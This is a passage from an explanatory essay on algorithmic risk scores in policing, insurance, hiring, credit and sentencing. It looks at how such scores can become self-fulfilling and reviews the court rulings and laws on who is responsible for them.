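Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman for the office who said in 2022 that the programme connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime. The help that the newspaper could identify was a card listing twenty local organisations. Property crime fell in Pasco, but it fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. These county-wide figures can't show whether the visits made people on the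 list more or less likely to offend. Comparing people who narrowly made the list with people who narrowly missed it would be more informative, but the office wouldn't release the date it added each name.

Four residents sued in 2021. In August 2024 the court held that the written policy wasn't unconstitutional in itself, and left a trial to decide whether deputies had habitually violated people's rights. The two sides settled that December, just before the trial. The residents received $105,000, and the sheriff promised never to return to a substantially similar programme. The court can enforce the agreement, which states that the checks went beyond the ordinary right to knock on a door and interfered with the residents' family lives and liberty. Wilson presents the settlement as an admission that the programme was unconstitutional, but it also states that the sheriff denies liability.

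By then the office had stopped using the scores. Checks fell from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022, and the sheriff blamed staff shortages and the need to deal with fentanyl. In January 2023 he introduced a new list of "focused offenders", which used no objective scoring but still allowed deputies to visit people at home. Police can therefore pick out people for repeated visits without a predictive score. Brewminate reports that in the same year the office denied ever having practised predictive policing. In 2020 it had told the Tampa Bay Times that it designed the old programme to reduce bias by using objective data.

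### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Older patients often need some weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A tool called nH Predict forecasts how long each patient will need. The insurer UnitedHealth bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, in 2020 and has used the tool for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the American public health insurance system for older people.

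The news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts. The company says the tool is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage.

If the 1% margin applied to each patient, a forecast of 20 days would leave staff less than five hours either way. If it applied to the average over many patients, a nurse who let one patient stay three days longer would have to cut three days from other patients' stays. Nobody can forecast recovery that precisely, so staff could meet such a goal only by making stays match the forecasts.

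If STAT's account is right, this is one of the clearest known cases of an organisation using a forecast as a target. Suppose the tool projects 16 days for a woman with a broken hip, and her doctor thinks she needs 25. If staff could treat the forecast as an estimate, the doctor's opinion would be a reason to revise it. Under the goal, the extra nine days would count against the employee who allowed them. The company's reply could also be true, because a tool with no formal power over coverage can still determine the outcome of most cases if managers judge the people who have that power by how closely they follow it.

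Errors would also be very hard to detect from the length of stays. If the insurer stops paying on day 16 and the woman can't afford to stay longer, her record will show a stay of 16 days, exactly as forecast. But the forecast was supposed to be about how long she needed to stay, which the record doesn't show. If the developer retrained the tool on such records, it would learn from the insurer's past decisions to stop paying. Better evidence of mistakes would come from patients who stayed on at their own expense, won an appeal or soon went back into hospital.

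The families of two members who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' judgments and led the insurer to cut off care too early, leaving families to pay. The court dismissed some claims because federal Medicare law overrides them but, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its own insurance contracts. So the case depends partly on who or what made the decisions that the contracts promised.

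According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over internal documents, siding at least partly with the families on six of seven categories of documents. The documents include records of how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) stresses that the order doesn't decide who is right.

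The case was still some way from trial in the second half of 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). UnitedHealth wanted to argue that courts shouldn't award damages that would in effect change prices a regulator has approved.

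The internal documents could show whether managers enforced the 1% goal and what happened to staff who missed it. They are less likely to show how much harm the forecasts did. Insurers limited rehabilitation long before they had such software, and a reviewer working without it might have stopped paying for the care of the woman with the broken hip on day 14 or day 30. Estimating the tool's effect would require a comparison with similar patients whose reviewers didn't use it.

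### One vendor, many employers

Véliz worries that if many employers use the same software, an applicant it rejects may become unemployable. The best-known example is Kyle Behm, an American job seeker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells his story from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One firm after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

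Researchers had little evidence of how common such cases are until Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from the vendor pymetrics for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games supposed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current staff played from how random people in its database played. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers probably rejected most of the others without anyone looking at their applications.

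So the score estimated how closely an applicant resembled current employees, not how well she would do the job. As with declined borrowers, a mistaken rejection would not show up in the data. If the employer later trained a new model on its current staff, many of those employees would be people the old model had recommended.

Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. On average, the models rejected about 42% of applications. If every position rejected applicants at that rate and independently of the others, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions, and about 1 in 6,000 for all ten. The researchers' baseline, which allows for differences in how selective positions are, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

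One possible reason is that Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two of those companies for the relevant jobs got the same score twice. Few applicants were in that position. A more common link was that Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for any further applications. Someone who played badly because she was ill could be judged on those results in every application she made during that time.

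Some applicants may also have been weaker, in which case separate human recruiters would have tended to reject the same people too. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The companies' rejections were close to independent, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that the clustering is distinctive to centralised software. But the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally attractive, so there were hardly any weak ones for every company to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from real differences between people. The pymetrics data also don't include an independent measure of how good the applicants were.

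The researchers also had 495 pymetrics models score each of 939 real applicants, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%, so the claim of unemployability, taken literally, is false for this vendor's software.

That is less comforting for someone looking for work, because the 52 models might be for jobs in other countries or professions, and a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. Among jobs that shared applicants with the ones a person had actually applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

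Hedden and Raghavan dispute the idea that shared hiring software shuts more people out of work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job, however many algorithms employers use. When the first employer hires the top candidate, the second moves on to the runner-up, so someone rejected by one employer may still be hired by another. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, but they see no general reason to expect it to exclude more people. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of ninety.

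This is a good answer to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it doesn't fully address Véliz's worry about what happens to a particular person over time. Suppose all 90 jobs come up again every year and the shared ranking never changes, so the same ten people are always out of work. If ten people were instead picked at random each year to miss out, any one person's chance of missing out three years running would be 1 in 1,000. The unemployment rate is 10% in both cases, but only the shared ranking creates a group of people who never work. Employers may then treat their long unemployment as a further reason to reject them, which would make their low ranking partly self-fulfilling. Nobody has shown that this happens with a real hiring score.

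Bommasani and colleagues found that overall figures for shared hiring software can also conceal discrimination in individual positions. American regulators usually look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. But when the researchers checked each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

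Much less is known about overlap across the rest of the market. More than 60 of the hundred largest American companies used the vendor HireVue in 2023, but companies that share a vendor may use different models, as most pymetrics clients did. Different vendors' models may also reject many of the same people if they are trained on similar data. The pymetrics records cover only the software's recommendations, so they don't show whom employers hired or whether people the software rejected ten times found work elsewhere. Applicants are suing Workday, another large supplier of hiring software, and more information may come out in court.

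## Who answers for a score: court rulings, statutes and proposals

Someone who loses a loan or a job because of a score may find that nobody accepts responsibility. The developer can say that it only supplied a prediction, and the deployer that the score was only one factor in its decision. If the person says the score was wrong, both can reply that she cannot prove it. Judges and legislators in Europe and the United States have started to address these defences, but most of their rules concern discrimination or access to information, and very few concern whether a score helped cause the outcome it predicted.

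### "We only predicted"

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions. UnitedHealth defends nH Predict with a similar argument.

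Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. It was less clear that a score was a decision, since a bank still had to act on it.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the GDPR doesn't define "decision" and that the word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that the bank almost always refuses the loan when a score is too low.

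The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring validly authorised it. That court had serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

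Under the ruling, how much a score resembles an order depends on how people use it. A score of 12% is a decision if SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses nearly everyone with that score, but it may be only an estimate if another bank weighs it against payslips and savings. The agency's legal duties therefore depend on how its clients use its scores, which the agency may not know.

Article 22 might not cover a European lender whose scores influence its decisions less strongly. The judges Angelova and her colleagues studied rejected most recommendations to detain, but the release rate still fell by 14 percentage points at the cut-off. If a lender followed its scores as loosely as those judges did, the scores would still change the result for 14 in every 100 applicants near the cut-off.

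The court was concerned with one effect, the refusal of credit. It did not need to ask whether being refused credit, or paying more for it, makes people more likely to get into financial trouble.

### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian case tested how much a scoring company has to tell the people it scores. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm sent her information that made her credit standing look very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

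Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain how it had scored CK, and in 2019 a court agreed that it had not told her enough. The firm sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the firm had complied. CK went back to court, where an expert recommended giving her the formula, the values the firm had assigned to her, and a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over the surrounding year.

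The CJEU took a different approach in its 2025 judgment, reproduced by the online law library BAILII. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A country can't settle the question in advance with a law that normally denies access to protect trade secrets.

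If the firm told CK that she would have got the contract had she lived at her address for three years instead of one, she could check the date and argue that moving house is a poor reason to doubt that she will pay €10 a month. But she would not learn what the refusal may do to her. This sort of explanation shows how the decision would change if the facts about her were different. Revealing a score's influence would take conditional forecasts for the same person under different decisions, such as a borrower's chance of default at 7% and at 14% interest. A firm could comply fully with the judgment without knowing whether its scores cause defaults.

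### Workday as the employer's agent

American courts have considered developers' responsibility mainly through discrimination law. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the software company Workday. He says employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Workday replied that it supplies software and is neither an employer nor an employment agency.

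The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint but let part of a revised one proceed in July 2024. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally, but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The large number of rejections and their timing supported Mobley's case. He had received rejection emails outside business hours and within an hour of applying, which suggested that no person had read his applications.

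The judge held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that this depends on whether employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to the vendor, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the judge's view that, on Mobley's account, the software was taking part in the decision and not just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose program removes everyone without the nursing licence a hospital requires is probably only carrying out the hospital's rule. But if its model ranks the licensed nurses and recommends the top third, the vendor is helping the hospital choose among them.

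In June 2026 Judge Lin went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held that the vendor is directly liable for its own conduct, regardless of its customers' liability. Workday responded that its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and look only at qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

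The same ruling let stand a claim that the software can screen out disabled people by treating employment gaps as a sign of illness. An applicant whose gap came from cancer treatment may have a case. If her gap came instead from the same software rejecting her at twenty other firms, that would be much closer to a self-fulfilling prediction, but discrimination law offers her no obvious claim unless the rejections also disproportionately affected a protected group.

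No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test as a low bar. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Workday asked the court in November 2026 to split the group of about 15,000 people into individual cases, with a hearing set for 9 March 2027. The judge had put off until this stage a dispute over whether the group should include applicants scored by HiredScore, a product that Workday says it acquired later and that uses different algorithms. The more the models differ, the harder it will be to show that everyone faced the same policy.

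### "It was one factor among many"

Deployers can admit to using a score and still deny that it made any difference. The best-known example is *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen analyse in detail. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, along with a warning against using them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge nevertheless listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, telling Loomis they suggested "you're extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received six years in prison and five of supervision.

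Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his right to due process. The trial court said that it had used them only to corroborate its other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score as one of many factors.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen find the trial court's answer unconvincing. It compares the sentence Loomis got with the sentence he would have got if the judge had ignored the scores. It doesn't say what he would have got if the scores had been different. Suppose a judge would respond to the same defendant as follows:

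| What the judge sees | Sentence |
|---|---|
| No score | Six years |
| A high score | Six years |
| A low score | Four years |

This judge could truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same without the high score. But if the score should have been low, the mistake added two years to the sentence.

The trial court's comparison matters because, if its answer was true, Loomis was no worse off than he would have been in a court without COMPAS. But once a judge consults a tool, the defendant has an interest in its being right. The state supreme court's reasoning supports this. It called the score helpful in giving the judge as much information as possible, and information can hardly help a judge choose a sentence that would be the same regardless.

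An experiment can answer one of these questions without answering the other. The trial in Dane County compared cases where the judge saw the score with cases where the judge didn't, so it tested the kind of claim the trial court made. To learn whether a different score would change the decision, researchers must compare similar people who got different scores. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the recommendation attached to a score. In Kentucky, that recommendation changed judges' decisions while the scores stayed the same.

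The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required written warnings in future reports that contain COMPAS scores. Judges must be told, for example, that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities. The court did not require a warning that the sentence itself might change the person's risk of reoffending.

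### "You cannot prove it false"

People can challenge a false statement about their past with a payslip or a court record, but they have no such evidence about next year. In *The Prediction Society*, Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue that privacy law overlooks this difference because it treats predictions like any other inference. A customer can correct a shop that wrongly infers from her purchases that she owns a dog, but neither she nor the shop can yet check a prediction that she will miss a payment next year.

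They identify four problems with algorithmic predictions about people:

- Fossilisation. Models learn from past data, so decisions based on them tend to preserve past patterns. A bank that has long avoided one neighbourhood will have few records of people there repaying their loans.
- Unfalsifiability. A prediction can't be verified until the time it refers to, so the person can't challenge it as false when the decision is made.
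- Preemptive intervention. Acting on the prediction can make it impossible ever to find out whether it would have come true. An applicant the bank refuses has no loan to repay.
- Self-fulfilment. Acting on the prediction can help to bring about what it predicted.

A right to correct data helps only with what goes into the score. If Dun & Bradstreet had the wrong address for CK, she could demand a correction. But suppose an applicant's file is accurate, and 12 of every 100 earlier borrowers with similar files defaulted. The applicant may object to being judged by what those borrowers did, or to what the decision will do to her, but her file contains no error to correct.

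Matsumi and Solove accept that individual complaints can't solve problems that arise across a whole society. Unfalsifiable predictions are a smaller problem for a regulator, who can compare a lender's scores with its default rates. But even if the scores match the default rates, the regulator still doesn't know how many borrowers defaulted because of the terms they were given.

In a draft of their article, as described on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, Matsumi and Solove propose that predictions be scientifically testable and have an expiry date. They also want people to be able to escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify.

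An expiry date would have stopped the Chicago police from relying on scores that nobody had updated for more than two years. It would do less to prevent self-fulfilling scores, because the new score would include the effects of the old one, such as a default on an expensive loan.

The right to escape is harder to apply. Read literally, it would cover almost everyone a bank turns down, because the refusal prevents anyone from checking the prediction. A more workable version might entitle a rejected applicant to a small trial loan. She would have a chance to show that she could repay, and the bank would learn how often the people it normally rejects do repay. But some of them would default, and somebody would have to cover the losses.

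### The rules in December 2026

The Jotwell review suggests that the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already addresses many of these problems. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. A programme like Pasco County's, which counted arrests and then had analysts pick the final names, would be hard to classify under these rules. The ban covers only predictions about people, so it generally doesn't apply to forecasts about places.

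The Act classes many other scores as high-risk, including those for lending, hiring, and life and health insurance. Developers of these scores must manage risks, examine their data for bias, and build in record-keeping and human oversight. Lenders, insurers and public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

One of these duties comes close to addressing self-fulfilling scores. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. This duty is an obvious fit for runaway patrol forecasts. But an insurer whose model never changes after release could comply even if its prices made customers ill.

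These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring, so developers may not meet them yet. At the same time, it proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

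In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must send her an adverse-action notice, which gives the main reasons or tells her how to get them. Federal rules don't allow the lender to say only that her score was too low. If it relied on a credit report, it must also tell her where the report came from so she can check it for mistakes. A reason such as "too many recent late payments" gives her something to dispute or improve. The lender can give accurate reasons without having studied how its refusals affect applicants.

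State and city rules mostly concern discrimination in hiring. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool, and Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. Mills also reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which could help researchers as well as people who sue.

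| Rule | Bias | Notice or explanation | Effect of a score on its own outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR rights on automated decisions | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI Act ban on predicting crime from profiling | Indirectly | No | Only by preventing the prediction |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Partly, for systems that keep learning |
| US adverse-action notices | Indirectly | Yes | No |
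| New York City's hiring audits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connecticut's bar on AI as a defence | Yes | No | No |

A lender could therefore treat every group equally, explain each refusal clearly and still cause some of the defaults it predicts, and none of these rules clearly requires it to check whether it does.

### Duties to test, and who should pay

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose holding the developers of recidivism tools accountable for harm that results if they don't supply a separate forecast for each possible sentence. Courts would also ask for an audit of a tool's effects before they start using it. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025), Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen extend the responsibility to regulators and policymakers, and apply it to predictive systems in general.

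Neither the developer nor the deployer can usually do this alone. The developer knows how it built the model and what data it used, but may never learn what clients did with the scores. A deployer such as a lender knows what interest rates it charged and who defaulted, but may have too few customers for a reliable test. A sensible division of duties would require deployers to keep the scores, decisions and outcomes together, and developers to pool these records across clients and analyse them. Regulators might also have to permit some experiments.

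Compensating individuals is harder. Suppose that 100 borrowers are charged 14% interest and 11 default, when only 8 would have defaulted at 7%. The higher rate caused three defaults, but nobody can tell which three. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. For each of the 11, the chance that the higher rate caused her default is 3 in 11, or 27%, so all 11 would lose their cases. If the true effect is as small as the Mexican credit card trial suggests, the chance falls to about 7%.

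A court could instead award each of the 11 borrowers 27% of her losses, which would make the lender pay for about three defaults in total. A regulator could reach a similar result with a fine. Either method needs a reliable estimate of the effect across the whole group, which requires that someone has done the tests.

Causing a default isn't necessarily wrong, either. Charging interest probably causes some defaults, but the borrowers who repay may be glad they got the loan. It would be fairer to hold a lender liable for failing to check whether its prices seriously affect defaults, or for ignoring such an effect once it had found one, than for every default its prices caused.

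How liability should be split between developer and deployer depends on what each knew. If a developer sells a score as the chance of default on a loan at 7% interest, and the lender uses it to justify charging 14%, most of the fault is the lender's. If the developer never said which interest rate the score assumed, it deserves a larger share of the blame. A 2024 Colorado law divided duties in roughly this way, requiring developers to tell deployers about a system's known risks and deployers to assess its impact. But that law was about discrimination, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

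From 9 December 2026, the EU's product liability rules will cover software newly placed on the market. They compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for an expensive loan or being turned down for a job. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm.

### Using fewer predictions

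In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them on that basis, and question whether organisations should do this at all. They raise seven objections and test them on eight real systems. They consider these to be flaws in the whole approach that better engineering won't remove.

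Wang and her colleagues would require organisations to answer several objections before relying on a system that uses predictions to make decisions about people. One is that accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to good decisions, partly because a decision can change the outcome. Another is that developers often predict a substitute for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. Social outcomes are also hard to predict by any method, and giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save.

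The early-warning scores in Wisconsin's schools support the first objection, since they ranked students accurately but did little, if anything, to help them graduate. The case is weaker where a score directs help to people in great danger, as in Chicago's trial of jobs and therapy. A false alarm there would have meant offering a job to a man who was not in danger, which is less harmful than wrongly denying a borrower a loan.

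Véliz would replace many predictions with clear criteria that people can contest, such as a limit of three missed payments. If the limit is published, a rejected borrower can dispute the facts, and a court can consider whether three is reasonable. Outsiders can also measure the limit's effects more easily by comparing people who missed two payments with people who missed three.

A decision based on clear criteria can still cause harm. A person who loses her credit because of a third missed payment may get into as much trouble as someone who loses it because of a score.

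### Going back to human forecasts

If a court stops using risk scores, judges will still have to guess who will reoffend, and Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that the effects of those guesses may be harder to trace.

A model is easier to test than a judge. An auditor can give a model the same file twice with one entry changed, or run hundreds of models on the same applicants, as researchers did with pymetrics. The judge in the Loomis case can't forget the high score and sentence Loomis again. Human forecasts are also not obviously better, since most of the judges in Angelova's study did worse than they would have by following the scores.

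A model is easier to audit only if somebody has access to it and keeps the necessary records. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both cited trade secrets when people asked how their scores worked. The argument for continuing to use scores is therefore much stronger for a lender that logs its decisions and opens them to outside researchers than for one that keeps everything secret.

Banning scores could also leave the harmful decision in place. After the Pasco County sheriff stopped using scores, his deputies could still visit people at home, but outsiders no longer had a points system to examine.
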